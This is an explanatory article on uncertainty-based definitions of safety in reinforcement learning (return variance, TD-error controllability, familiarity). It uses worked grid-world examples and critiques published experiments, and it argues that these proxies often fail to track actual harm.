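# Safety as the avoidance of variance or uncertainty in reinforcement learning, and where the definition fails

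## Reinforcement learning, uncertainty and harm: the terms needed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to park cars, balance poles, hover helicopters and run simulated companies. Errors in tasks like these can be expensive, since a bad choice can crash the helicopter or bankrupt the company.

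*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize expected long-run reward in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters, during learning or afterwards. This definition doesn't specify what "safe" means, and researchers have interpreted the word in many ways. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 papers published between 2017 and 2022 and found no general definition of risk in the field. Some work defines risk by the randomness of the environment, some by states the agent must not enter, and some by a separate cost.

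Some definitions of safety are based on uncertainty. They count an agent as safe if its results vary little, if its predictions are rarely far off, or if it keeps to situations it knows well.

### A robot and a wet floor

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes an action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

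In a simple example, a delivery robot moves on a three-by-three grid of squares. It starts at the west end of the middle row, and its goal is at the east end. The square between them is wet. When the robot drives east from the wet square, it reaches the goal nine times out of ten. Otherwise it slides into the square to the south, which is an open stairwell. Every other move goes where the robot steers. An episode (one complete attempt) ends when the robot reaches the goal or falls down the stairwell. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and every other move, including a fall, earns 0.

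A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The two policies that matter on this floor are the shortcut, which goes east twice over the wet square, and the detour, which goes north, east, east and south along the dry top row.

The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor gamma (γ) per step:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the detour always yields 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729, because the reward arrives on the fourth move. The shortcut yields 0.9 when it works and 0 when it doesn't, so its expected return is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that maximizes expected return takes the shortcut.

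The value function V gives, for each state, the return the agent can expect from there on under a given policy. For the shortcut, the wet square has value 0.9 and the starting square 0.81. The robot does not know these numbers at first and has to estimate them, and a common way to do so is temporal-difference (TD) learning. After each move the agent compares the value it had predicted with the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the state it has reached. The gap between them is the TD error:

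δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Suppose that partway through training the robot's estimates are 0.5 for the starting square and 0.7 for the wet one. It drives from the starting square to the wet one and receives a reward of 0. The TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.13. The starting square turned out a little better than predicted, so the robot raises its estimate for that square by a fraction of the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.513.

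More practice brings the estimates close to the true values, but it does not bring every TD error to zero. Even when the robot's estimate for the wet square is exactly right at 0.9, the error is +0.1 if it reaches the goal and −0.9 if it falls. These errors average to zero when weighted by their probabilities.

### Chance and ignorance

Those leftover errors come from chance, while the error of 0.13 came partly from inexperience. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment that more data does not remove. Somebody who has watched ten thousand throws of a fair die still cannot predict the next one. Epistemic uncertainty is the agent's own lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. If a die that nobody has ever rolled comes from a box in which some dice may be loaded, the next throw is uncertain partly because nobody knows whether the die is fair. A few hundred throws would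 remove most of that part of the uncertainty.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can look identical from outside. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but only the question about the word can be settled, by looking in a dictionary. The distinction may be irrelevant if the person has to bet at once. It starts to matter when there are other options, such as declining to bet, waiting, or looking the word up, as is the case for an agent that can stop and ask for help.

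The border is less firm than the examples suggest, because what counts as reducible depends on what the learner can observe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes of data that overlap on one measurement can separate cleanly when the learner has a second. If the delivery robot had a sensor for water depth, some of its slides might no longer look like chance. Usage also varies. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares the terms used in physics and machine learning, observes that machine-learning researchers usually use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean uncertainty in a model's parameters after training. That meaning leaves out other things the agent does not know.

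In reinforcement learning, the distinction yields two kinds of danger, which Villalobos-Arias and colleagues call domain risk and exploration risk. Domain risk requires aleatoric uncertainty, where the agent picks an action that may or may not bring a penalty. Exploration risk comes from what the agent has not yet tried. Their example is a hole in an environment without randomness. The agent may well fall in while learning, but once it knows where the hole is, it can always walk around it.

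### Harm, and whether the reward records it

Harm is damage that the designers want to prevent, whether or not the reward reflects it. In the wet floor example, the reward doesn't reflect it, because a fall earns 0, the same as a move across dry tiles. The agent loses only the reward it would otherwise have collected after the fall. This loss is too small to justify the detour, so an agent that maximizes expected return crosses the wet floor and falls down the stairs on one trip in ten.

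Designers can write harm into the reward. If the stairwell carries a penalty of 1, the expected return of the shortcut drops to 0.72, just below the detour's 0.729, so the robot takes the detour. A penalty of 0.8 would be too small to change its route. Some standard tasks include such a penalty, such as the helicopter task that García and Fernández discuss, where a crash brings a very large negative reward. Others leave it out. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) uses a grid in which the agent receives 1 at a goal and 0 everywhere else, including on dangerous squares.

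Harm can also be represented by error states, which someone has marked as dangerous or forbidden independently of the reward. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) tie the term to physical consequences. In their account, reaching an error state ends the episode and damages the agent, the learning system or "any external entities". That last phrase includes bystanders, whose injuries may never be reflected in the agent's returns.

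Error-state risk is the probability that a policy ever enters an error state. It is 0.1 for the shortcut and 0 for the detour. Geibel (2001) introduced this measure in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, where error states are called fatal states, and contrasted it with the usual notion of risk at the time, which mostly concerned the variance of the return. An agent can estimate error-state risk in the same way it estimates values, using a second, undiscounted signal that is 1 on entering an error state and 0 otherwise. Since the episode ends at the error state, the signal sums to either 1 or 0, and its expected sum is the probability of entering an error state. The designer can then cap that probability and let the agent maximize return under the cap, which makes the task a constrained decision process.

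This approach requires someone to list the error states, but nobody can write a complete list for a robot in a hospital or a car in traffic. The agent must also learn where the risk lies. García and Fernández point out that with TD methods it has to visit error states repeatedly, such as crashing the helicopter or bankrupting the company, before its estimate is accurate enough to guide its actions.

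### Three definitions that need no list

The uncertainty-based definitions avoid the list.

- **Low variance of the return:** a policy is safe to the extent that its return stays close to its average from one episode to the next.
- **Small TD errors:** a state or action is safe to the extent that the agent's value predictions there turn out to be nearly right.
- **Low epistemic uncertainty:** an agent is safe as long as it keeps to states and actions that it has enough experience to judge.

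Variance is the expected squared distance of the return from its mean. Advocates of avoiding it were responding to a real gap in the standard objective, expected return, which rates a steady 0.81 and a gamble that averages 0.81 as equally good. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, argue from practical experience that many applications need robust control, which expected return alone does not provide.

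The case for small TD errors rests on the intuition that an agent is safer in states where it has more control. In *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, Gehring and Precup (2013) write that, to stay safe, an agent should "seek out states where the effects of its actions are easier to predict", which they call more controllable.

García and Fernández's 2014 paper on safe exploration gives an unusually blunt version of the third definition. The agent stores states it has visited, and a new state is "known" if it lies within a set distance of a stored one. Known states have risk 0 and all others have risk 1. García and Fernández explicitly assume that every error state lies in the unknown region, and their step from "unfamiliar" to "dangerous" is justified only to the extent that this assumption holds.

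These measures were attractive because the agent can compute all of them from its own experience. It can estimate variance from the returns of past episodes, and a TD learner already calculates its errors in order to learn. It can estimate familiarity by counting visits, measuring the distance to stored states, or comparing several separately trained models. A designer can apply the same measure to a helicopter and then to a tax office without first working out what can go wrong in a tax office. García and Fernández say that a risk measure should generalize in this way to any risky domain and not depend on the nature of the task. They give the agent's level of knowledge about a state as one example, but they do not think variance qualifies. Each of the three measures is therefore a proxy for harm, which the agent cannot measure.

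In the same survey, García and Fernández sort safe reinforcement learning methods by what they change. Some change the optimization criterion, the quantity the agent tries to maximize. Others keep expected return as the goal and change exploration, the way the agent picks actions while learning.

| What the method alters | Group | How it works | Uncertainty measures in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
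| Optimization criterion | Worst case | Maximize the return in the worst scenario | None of the three directly |
| Optimization criterion | Risk-sensitive | Trade return against a measure of risk | Variance of the return; TD errors, with bad surprises weighted more heavily |
| Optimization criterion | Constrained | Maximize return within fixed limits | A ceiling on the variance |
| Optimization criterion | Other | Borrow measures from finance | Return relative to its variability |
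| Exploration | External knowledge | Learn from demonstrations or a teacher | A request for help in unknown states |
| Exploration | Risk-directed | Steer exploration by a risk measure | A bonus for states with small TD errors |

A variance penalty changes which policy the agent is aiming for, while Gehring and Precup's bonus for small TD errors changes where the agent goes during training without changing the value estimates themselves. The agent has to learn which states have small TD errors before the bonus can guide it, so it has little protection in its first episodes, when it has learned least. A check for unfamiliar states works from the beginning, but it evaluates the state the agent is already in, and García and Fernández note that it may be too late to react by then.

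In the wet-floor example, all three proxies keep the robot away from the stairs. The variance of the return is 0.0729 for the shortcut and zero for the detour. After training, the detour produces no TD errors, while the shortcut keeps producing errors of +0.1 and −0.9. A robot that avoids what it doesn't know will also prefer the detour if it has driven the top row many times and never touched the wet square.

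But if the stairwell is replaced with a rubber mat that stops the robot and ends the episode with a reward of 0, the variance is still 0.0729 and the TD errors are the same, although nothing on the floor can now hurt anyone. Now suppose the stairwell is back, but the robot has crossed the wet square a thousand times, been retrieved and repaired after each fall, and never seen the top row. Its estimate of the odds of a slide is now almost exact, so a rule against the unfamiliar keeps it on the dangerous route. The proxies worked at first because of facts about that particular floor and robot that are not part of the definitions. This raises the question of when avoiding uncertainty also avoids harm.

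## Penalizing the variance of the return

Variance has the longest history of the three proxies, beginning in finance. In *Portfolio Selection*, Markowitz (1952) considered how an investor should divide money among securities. He used a rule that treats expected return as desirable and variance of return as undesirable. He rejected the rule of simply maximizing expected return, both as a description of investors and as advice to them.

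Markowitz's investor decides once how to divide money among securities, but an agent in a Markov decision process decides at every step, and each decision affects the choices it faces later. Sobel (1982), in *The variance of discounted Markov decision processes*, gave formulas for the variance of the return in this setting and briefly discussed why they are awkward to optimize. Sobel offered no algorithm, as *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) points out. Filar, Kallenberg and Lee (1989), in *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes*, added a penalty for variability in the stream of rewards to the objective and used nonlinear programs to look for good policies.

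The mean-variance objective that reinforcement learning uses today is

J = E[R] − ψ · Var(R)

where R is the return and ψ (psi) is the penalty weight. With ψ = 0 the agent maximizes expected return as usual. On the wet floor, the shortcut scores 0.81 − 0.0729ψ and the detour scores 0.729, so the robot takes the detour once ψ exceeds about 1.11. That threshold depends on the units of the reward. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, means grow tenfold and variances a hundredfold, and the threshold drops to 0.111. A given ψ therefore has no fixed meaning across tasks, and designers have to tune it for each one.

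In *Safe Policy Learning with Constrained Return Variance*, Jain treats safety as minimizing an agent's "erratic or harmful behavior" by constraining the variance of the return. Jain argues that this variance makes an agent behave inconsistently, so "unsafe states which exhibit harmful or abrupt behavior would have a higher variance". The argument holds if harm changes the reward and occurs unpredictably, both of which Jain assumes.

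### Building up the variance from TD errors

An agent could estimate variance by finishing many episodes and measuring how far the returns spread. That is slow and doesn't show which action caused the spread. A recursion solves both problems by letting the agent update its variance estimate after every move.

Let Q(s, a) be the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Write Rₜ for the return from step t onward, and Qₜ for the value of the state and action at that step. Since Rₜ = rₜ + γRₜ₊₁, adding and subtracting γQₜ₊₁ gives

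Rₜ − Qₜ = (rₜ + γQₜ₊₁ − Qₜ) + γ(Rₜ₊₁ − Qₜ₊₁)

The first bracket is the TD error δₜ, so the surprise in the whole return is the surprise at this step plus the discounted surprise from later steps.

Squaring both sides and averaging turns the left side into the variance. The right side has three terms: the expected squared TD error, γ² times the variance from the next step, and a cross term, 2γ times the average of δₜ(Rₜ₊₁ − Qₜ₊₁). The cross term is zero. Once the next state and action are known, later returns scatter around Qₜ₊₁ with an average deviation of zero, whatever δₜ was. What remains is

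Var(s, a) = E[δ² + γ² · Var(s′, a′)]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action.

The wet-floor example confirms this. The trained robot's TD errors at the wet square, +0.1 and −0.9, have an expected square of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The episode ends there, so 0.09 is also the variance from that square. The move from the starting square to the wet one is deterministic, so its TD error is 0 once the estimates are right. The variance from the start is therefore 0.09 times the squared discount factor, 0.81, which gives 0.0729, as before.

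This equation has the same form as the one for ordinary values, with δ² in place of the reward and γ² in place of the discount factor, so any method that learns values can also learn variances. The equation also relates the variance to controllability, which depends on the size of the TD error at one state and action, while the variance adds up squared TD errors over the rest of the episode.

*Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Jain, Patil and colleagues, 2021) calls this the direct approach. The older, indirect approach learns the average return and the average squared return, then subtracts the square of the first from the second. The direct estimator comes from Sherstan and colleagues (2018), who found it better behaved than the indirect one when value estimates are noisy.

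### A noisy short path and a quiet long one

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can reach a goal worth 50 by two paths. The short path takes 6 steps and gives random rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 8 on steps 3 and 4. The long path takes 10 steps and gives no reward before the goal.

The random rewards average zero, so the mean returns differ only because of the delay. They are 50 × 0.99⁵ = 47.55 for the short path and 50 × 0.99⁹ = 45.68 for the long one. The long path has no variance. For the short path, the recursion works backward from the goal. The variance is 0 after step 4, 8² = 64 just before step 4, and 64 + 0.9801 × 64 = 126.7 just before step 3. Two more steps of discounting reduce it to 121.7 at the start.

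| | Short path | Long path |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 47.55 | 45.68 |
| Variance of the return | 121.7 | 0 |
| Score with ψ = 0.01 | 46.33 | 45.68 |
| Score with ψ = 0.02 | 45.11 | 45.68 |

The paths tie at ψ = 1.87 / 121.7, or about 0.0154, and the agent takes the long path when ψ is higher. If the random rewards follow a bell curve, the short path still gives the higher return in about 57% of episodes.

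### The variance-penalized actor-critic

Jain and colleagues turned the recursion into a learning algorithm, the variance-penalized actor-critic (VPAC). An actor-critic method trains a policy (the actor), which picks actions, together with a value estimator (the critic), which evaluates them. VPAC adds a variance estimator.

1. The agent acts, receives a reward, reaches a new state and draws its next action from the current policy.
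2. It computes the TD error δ from the reward and its two Q estimates.
3. The critic shifts its estimate for the current state and action by a fraction of δ.
4. The variance estimator computes an error of its own, δ² + γ²Var(next) − Var(current), and shifts by a fraction of that.
5. The policy changes the probability of the action just taken according to the score Q − ψ · Var. Later steps in an episode count for less, with the value term shrinking by γ per step and the variance term by γ².

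The three components should learn at different speeds, with the critic fastest and the policy slowest. The recursion is exact only if the value estimates are right. While they are wrong, δ² includes their errors, and the variance estimator counts those errors as randomness. Jain and colleagues prove that, with suitably separated speeds and finitely many states and actions, the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, which small changes won't improve, though a very different policy might be better. In their main experiment, however, the critic and the variance estimator had the same step size, 0.5, because keeping the two close worked better in tuning.

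Confusing ignorance with randomness can make the agent less likely to repeat a good move. Suppose all estimates start at zero and the agent reaches a goal worth 50 for the first time, on a step with no randomness. The TD error is 50 and its square is 2,500. With step sizes of 0.5, the critic's estimate becomes 25 and the variance estimate becomes 1,250. Leaving aside the discount weights, any ψ above 0.02 now gives the winning move a negative score, so the policy makes that move less likely. More visits would correct the estimates, but the agent is now less likely to make them. This may partly explain why Jain and colleagues found that very high values of ψ curbed exploration and hurt performance.

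### Frozen cells and running robots

Jain and colleagues ran their main test on a standard grid of four rooms connected by hallways. They added a patch of "frozen" cells, where the reward is random with mean 0 and standard deviation 8. The goal gives 50, all other cells give 0, and γ is 0.99. They compared VPAC with an ordinary actor-critic and with two versions of an earlier method that estimates variance indirectly. They ran each algorithm 100 times and measured variance by rolling out 800 episodes per policy at points during training.

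With ψ tuned to 0.015, VPAC had about the same average return as the others, and its return varied significantly less. The ordinary agent went through the frozen patch, while the penalized one took a longer route through the lower hallway. With a discount factor of 0.99, the few extra steps barely reduced the return.

The means are equal by design, so an agent that maximizes expected return has no reason to avoid the frozen cells. If an agent does avoid them, the penalty must be the cause. The grid is therefore a good test of whether the algorithm can find and avoid variance, but it doesn't test for harm, because nothing in the frozen cells can hurt anyone. A visit there is as likely to raise the return as to lower it, and on average it does neither. Jain's earlier paper nevertheless labels the same kind of region "unsafe" and describes an agent that goes around it as safe. This is true by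 definition if safety means avoiding variance, but the experiment contains no damage for the agent to prevent.

Jain and colleagues also tested VPAC on running robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They added the variance penalty to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, and compared the result with plain PPO over 100 episodes per trained policy.

| Robot | Mean score, PPO | Mean score, VPAC | Variance, PPO | Variance, VPAC |
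|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,557 | 1,373 | 160,000 | 10,000 |
| Hopper | 1,944 | 1,624 | 660,000 | 400,000 |
| Walker2d | 3,058 | 2,625 | 1,210,000 | 920,000 |

The variance fell by 24% to 93%, but the mean also fell, by 12% to 16%. Jain and colleagues say that VPAC "suffers slightly" in its mean performance. The trade looks worse in standard deviations, which are easier to compare with means. For Walker2d, the standard deviation fell only from 1,100 to about 960. An episode one standard deviation below the mean scores about 1,960 under PPO and 1,670 under VPAC. For Hopper, the corresponding scores are about 1,130 and 990. On these two robots, the steadier policy does worse both on average and in a fairly bad episode. For HalfCheetah, the penalty did improve the poorer episodes, raising the score one standard deviation below the mean from about 1,160 to 1,270.

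These figures describe scores, not falls or broken legs. Jain's earlier MuJoCo results are even weaker evidence of safety in use, because they show how much scores differed between training runs (20 for HalfCheetah and 5 for a humanoid robot). A small spread means that training reliably produces similar agents, but it doesn't show that any one of them behaves consistently.

### Replacing the variance estimator

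VPAC needs an extra learned component with its own step size, and errors in that component can mislead the policy. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, replace it with statistics that the agent computes from its value estimates. They offer two versions:

- **Random scaling** tracks how far each value estimate has wandered around its own running average during training. Noisy rewards keep shaking the estimates, so a noisy cell gets a high figure.
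- **Bootstrapping** keeps ten extra tables of value estimates. Each table learns from a random half of the agent's experience, and the spread among the ten serves as the variance.

Both versions cap the penalty. Panda and colleagues tested them on a 12-by-12 grid with a frozen zone in the middle, where the rewards again have the same mean as elsewhere. Without a penalty, the variance of the return settled at about 3,000. With random scaling and a penalty weight of 0.1, it settled at about 500, which is 83% lower, while the average return stayed at roughly 35 to 40. In a variant of the task with continuous positions instead of cells, the variance fell by 40% to 50%.

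Both statistics measure how unsettled the agent's estimates are, not the variance of the return. An estimate can be unsettled because the rewards are noisy or because the agent is still learning, and Panda and colleagues acknowledge that bootstrapping mainly picks up epistemic uncertainty. Their convergence proof requires only that the penalty stay bounded, not that it approach the true variance, so a fixed penalty on arbitrarily chosen cells would also meet the condition. The evidence that the method reduces variance is therefore experimental.

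Part of that evidence comes from a factory. Panda and colleagues took 58,240 sensor readings from a line that makes superconducting wire and fitted a model to them. They then trained agents in the model to adjust the current and voltage of a heater. The aim is a high critical current, which is the most current the wire can carry without resistive loss. The random noise in the simulation came from a formula that Panda and colleagues wrote, under which noise grows near the limits of the heater's range and after abrupt adjustments. The results for random scaling were:

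| Penalty weight | Mean critical current (amperes) | Standard deviation of the return | Mean return in the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 339.7 | 6.78 | 50.77 |
| 0.001 | 332.7 | 5.11 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 318.3 | 2.52 | 52.55 |
| 0.1 | 322.6 | 2.52 | 52.20 |
| 1.0 | 329.3 | 4.16 | 53.43 |

A penalty weight of 0.01 cut the standard deviation of the return by 63% and reduced the critical current by about 6%. At a weight of 1.0, returns varied more than at 0.01 or 0.1. Panda and colleagues attribute this to the agent settling on nearly constant actions, which look steady from step to step but add up to less consistent episodes. They conclude that too heavy a penalty harms both objectives, but their figures don't support this, because the mean current was higher at 1.0 than at 0.01 or 0.1. The average over the worst tenth of episodes, a conditional value at risk (CVaR), was also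 best at 1.0, so a designer who cares about bad episodes would choose a different weight from one who cares about spread.

Bootstrapping did less well here. At a weight of 0.01, its variance penalty raised the standard deviation of the returns to 5.55, from 4.48 without the penalty. Panda and colleagues explain that most of the randomness in this task is aleatoric, which the disagreement among the tables hardly reflects.

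The factory is nevertheless a better case for penalizing variance than the frozen cells are. Wire that varies along its length is partly out of specification, and the manufacturer loses money on it. Because the inconsistency is itself the damage, measuring it comes close to measuring harm.

### Hard to compute and odd to watch

Finding the policy that best trades mean against variance is much harder than estimating the variance of a given policy. To maximize expected return, an agent can plan backward from the end, because the best continuation from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, show that this property, Bellman's principle of optimality, fails once variance counts. The variance of the return R equals E[R²] − (E[R])², and the squared mean depends on every possible course of the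 episode, so whether a return of 10 adds to the variance depends on what the agent would have earned if things had gone differently.

They prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the input. Their proof considers only whether any policy has a return that never varies, and it uses the old puzzle of whether a given list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

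The puzzle becomes a decision process if each episode starts with a coin flip. On heads, the episode ends with a total reward of 0. On tails, the agent goes through one state for each number on the list, and in each state it chooses whether to gain or lose that amount. Since heads always gives 0, the return never varies only if tails always gives 0 too, which requires the gains to equal the losses. For the list 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, the agent can gain 3 and 2 and lose the rest. For a long list of large numbers, nobody knows a fast way to tell whether such a choice exists. Maximizing expected return in the same process is easy, because the agent takes the gain every time.

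This result concerns the worst case, and small problems like the wet floor remain easy. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also give methods that work tolerably when rewards are small whole numbers. These methods add the reward collected so far to the description of the state, which makes the problem much bigger. If no reward on a 12-by-12 grid exceeds 50 and episodes last up to 500 steps, the 144 cells become about 7.2 million combinations of cell and running total. Even then, the methods can only approximate the best trade-off for most limits on the variance. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) noted that no approach yet existed for solving the finite-horizon problem efficiently.

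The running total has to be part of the state because the best action can depend on past rewards. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give a two-stage example. The agent can stop immediately with a total of 0, or it can accept a gamble that gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal chance and then choose a further reward of 0 or 1. The designer allows no variance in the total. An agent that ignores its past can only stop, because accepting the gamble would make its total vary. An agent that remembers the gamble's result can accept it and then take the further 1 only if the gamble gave 0, so its total is always 1.

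After a win, the agent refuses a free reward, and it can do the same when a penalty replaces the strict limit. Always taking the final 1 gives a mean return of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so refusing it after a win scores higher once ψ exceeds 2. Mannor and Tsitsiklis add that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards "may actively seek to incur losses" later on. A small change to their example shows why this matters for safety. If the gamble is compulsory and the final choice is between 0 and −1, the best policy with ψ above 2 takes the −1 whenever the gamble has paid off. If the −1 stands for a dropped parcel, the agent drops the parcel on purpose after a win, because that makes its return the same as if it had lost.

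Randomizing can also help an agent earn a higher mean return within a limit on its variance. Suppose one action always yields 0, another yields a reward with mean 1 and variance 1, and the variance limit is 0.5. An agent that must commit to one action has to choose the first. If it instead picks the risky action a quarter of the time, its mean is 0.25 and its variance is 0.44, which is within the limit. An agent that can't randomize can get the same effect by basing its choice on an earlier event with no bearing on the rewards, such as which of two equivalent doors it came through.

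VPAC largely avoids this odd behavior because its policies depend on the current state and not on the rewards collected so far. In the two-stage example, a VPAC agent could not refuse the reward only after a win. However, Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that policies that ignore past rewards can do strictly worse on the mean-variance criterion, and that finding the best of them is NP-hard even when all the numbers involved are small. The odd behavior can also return if the agent observes information about its past rewards. For example, a trading program that sees its own account balance could learn to throw money away after a good month.

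*Replay For Safety* (Szlak and Shamir, 2021) gets around the problem by using the variance of each action's immediate reward instead of the variance of the whole return. The agent stores its experiences and learns by replaying them. For actions with highly variable rewards, it replays the worst experiences most often, so it comes to expect bad results from those actions and avoids them. Past luck no longer matters, because a good start doesn't change the variance of the next reward. Unlike a variance penalty, this method also doesn't treat pleasant surprises the same way as unpleasant ones. But some risks don't show up in the immediate reward. If a slip on the wet floor led to a long corridor instead of a stairwell, every reward along the way could be perfectly predictable while the return still depended on whether the robot had slipped.

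## Using the size of the temporal-difference error as a safety signal

A slip into a long corridor produces a TD error, even when the reward on that move is the same as usual, because the robot lands on a square worth less than it predicted. Gehring and Precup built a safety signal from such errors and called it controllability.

The controllability of action a in state s is the negative of the average size of the TD error there:

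C(s, a) = −E[|δ|]

The highest possible value is zero, which means that the agent's predictions always come true. The agent estimates C with a running average, which it updates after each move:

C ← C − α′(|δ| + C)

Here α′ is a learning rate, set lower than the one for the values so that the values settle first. If C stands at −2 and the next error is 5, then with α′ = 0.01 the estimate moves to −2.03. When choosing an action, the agent usually takes the one with the highest score

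Q(s, a) + ωC(s, a)

where ω (omega) is the weight on controllability. With ω = 0 the agent relies on its values alone.

Gehring and Precup use absolute errors instead of squared ones because a few outliers can dominate an average of squares, and TD errors are noisy while the agent is still learning. This choice has a drawback for safety, since the outlier may be the accident. Suppose a move gives a reward of −1,000 once in a thousand tries and 0 otherwise. Once the agent has learned the correct values, the standard deviation of its error on that move is about 32, but the average absolute error is only about 2.

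### Slippery patches and a helicopter

Gehring and Precup's first test used an 18-by-18 grid with a fixed goal. An ordinary move gives a reward of −1, while a move out of a slippery patch gives a random reward drawn uniformly from −12 to 10. Those random rewards also average −1, so the patches are no more harmful than the frozen cells in the variance experiments. Over 10,000 trials of 2,400 episodes each, the agent's controllability estimates correctly identified the patches. With the bonus, the agent learned faster and its returns varied less than without it.

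The success is a little surprising, because the noise comes when the agent leaves a patch square, not when it enters one. Once the values are right, all four actions inside a patch have equally low controllability, and moving into the patch produces almost no error. A fully trained agent at the edge, where it could still go around, would get hardly any warning. A fixed learning rate probably helps, because it keeps the values inside the patch changing, so entering it stays somewhat unpredictable. For a different test, Gehring and Precup introduce a version that looks ahead by adding the discounted controllability of the next state and action, much as the variance recursion adds up later variance.

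Gehring and Precup's helicopter task is better evidence because the helicopter can crash. The agent has to keep a simulated helicopter hovering near a point in random winds. It observes 12 numbers describing position, speed and orientation, and chooses among 256 rotor settings. The episode ends if the helicopter crashes or drifts away, and the penalty is larger the earlier this happens. Across 50 runs per setting, agents with a controllability bonus stayed in the air significantly longer than agents without one, even though the experiment used a learning rate tuned for the agent without the bonus.

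With ω = 50, flight times improved drastically early in training, but the agent became too cautious, explored too little and learned a suboptimal policy. Gehring and Precup suggest lowering ω as training goes on.

Their explanation for the early gains depends on the task. One bad action can crash a helicopter, while keeping it in the air takes many good ones. The agent can usually return to the same state later, so it loses little by putting off an action it doesn't understand yet. An agent that survives longer also gets more experience per episode.

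### Safe Option-Critic

*Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018) extended controllability to agents that plan with options, which are courses of action lasting several steps, such as going to the market. Each option has a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. When one option stops, a higher-level policy picks the next. The paper builds on the option-critic method, which learns options from experience instead of having a designer specify them.

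Safe Option-Critic maximizes

Q(s₀, w₀) + ψC(s₀, w₀)

where s₀ is the first state of the episode, w₀ is the first option, and C is now the negative of the average *squared* TD error.

The 2018 formula defines the temporal-difference error as the expected reward plus the average value over all possible next states, minus Q. But once Q is correct, it equals that sum, so the error is zero for every action, however random its results, and the penalty vanishes.

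Suppose an action always gives a reward of 0 and leads with equal chance to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, with no discounting. The correct value of the action is 5. The 2018 formula gives 0 + 5 − 5 = 0. An agent that uses the value of the state it actually reached gets an error of +5 or −5, so the average squared error is 25.

The journal version, *Safe option-critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2021), replaces the expected reward with the reward the agent received. Randomness in the reward now affects the error, but the formula still averages over next states, so the action in the example still gets an error of zero.

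The algorithms in both versions instead compute the error from the reward received and the state reached, so the experiments penalize randomness in both. The 2021 derivation doesn't quite cover this, because it drops a term on the grounds that the averaged error doesn't change when the policy changes. A sampled error does change, because the policy affects how much better one possible next state is than another. Jain and colleagues give the same cancellation as their reason for leaving the penalty out of the rule that decides when an option stops. The experiments therefore test a reasonable heuristic rather than the objective in the derivation.

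In a four-room grid with frozen cells and in a continuous world with a puddle in the middle, the penalized agents mostly went around the noisy region, and their returns varied less. In both environments, the noisy rewards had the same mean as the ordinary reward. The penalty applies only to the first state and option of an episode, but these episodes start at random positions, so nearly every state is sometimes the first.

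Jain and colleagues also tested their agent on a task where a cart balances a pole. The reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up, so noisy rewards can't be the source of the errors. With ψ = 0.25, the agent learned faster and its returns varied less. As with the helicopter, a longer episode means the agent delayed a real failure.

In the largest test, they trained agents on three Atari games for 80 million frames, then played 100 games with each. The table gives the mean score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

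| Penalty weight ψ | Ms. Pac-Man | Amidar | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,285 (757) | 761 (204) | 16,881 (6,107) |
| 0.05 | 2,481 (909) | 569 (159) | 17,642 (3,347) |
| 0.10 | 2,711 (599) | 925 (212) | 14,490 (5,962) |
| 0.15 | 2,056 (468) | 781 (169) | 1,478 (962) |
| 0.25 | 2,290 (855) | 459 (108) | 298 (134) |

In each game, at least one penalty weight beats no penalty, but the weight differs between games, and Jain and colleagues picked the best one from these same results. A weight of 0.05 nearly halves the spread in Q*bert, but it lowers the Amidar score by a quarter and widens the spread in Ms. Pac-Man. With 100 games per setting, the gain of 761 points in the Q*bert mean is only about 1.1 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The journal version prints the same figures but describes them as averages over five training runs, so it is hard to know how much the luck of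 a single run matters.

In Q*bert, the score falls by 91% at a weight of 0.15 and by 98% at 0.25. The agent with 298 points has by far the smallest standard deviation, so a designer who judged safety by spread alone would choose it. Jain and colleagues report that agents become extremely risk-averse above 0.3, but in Q*bert the score collapses at half that weight.

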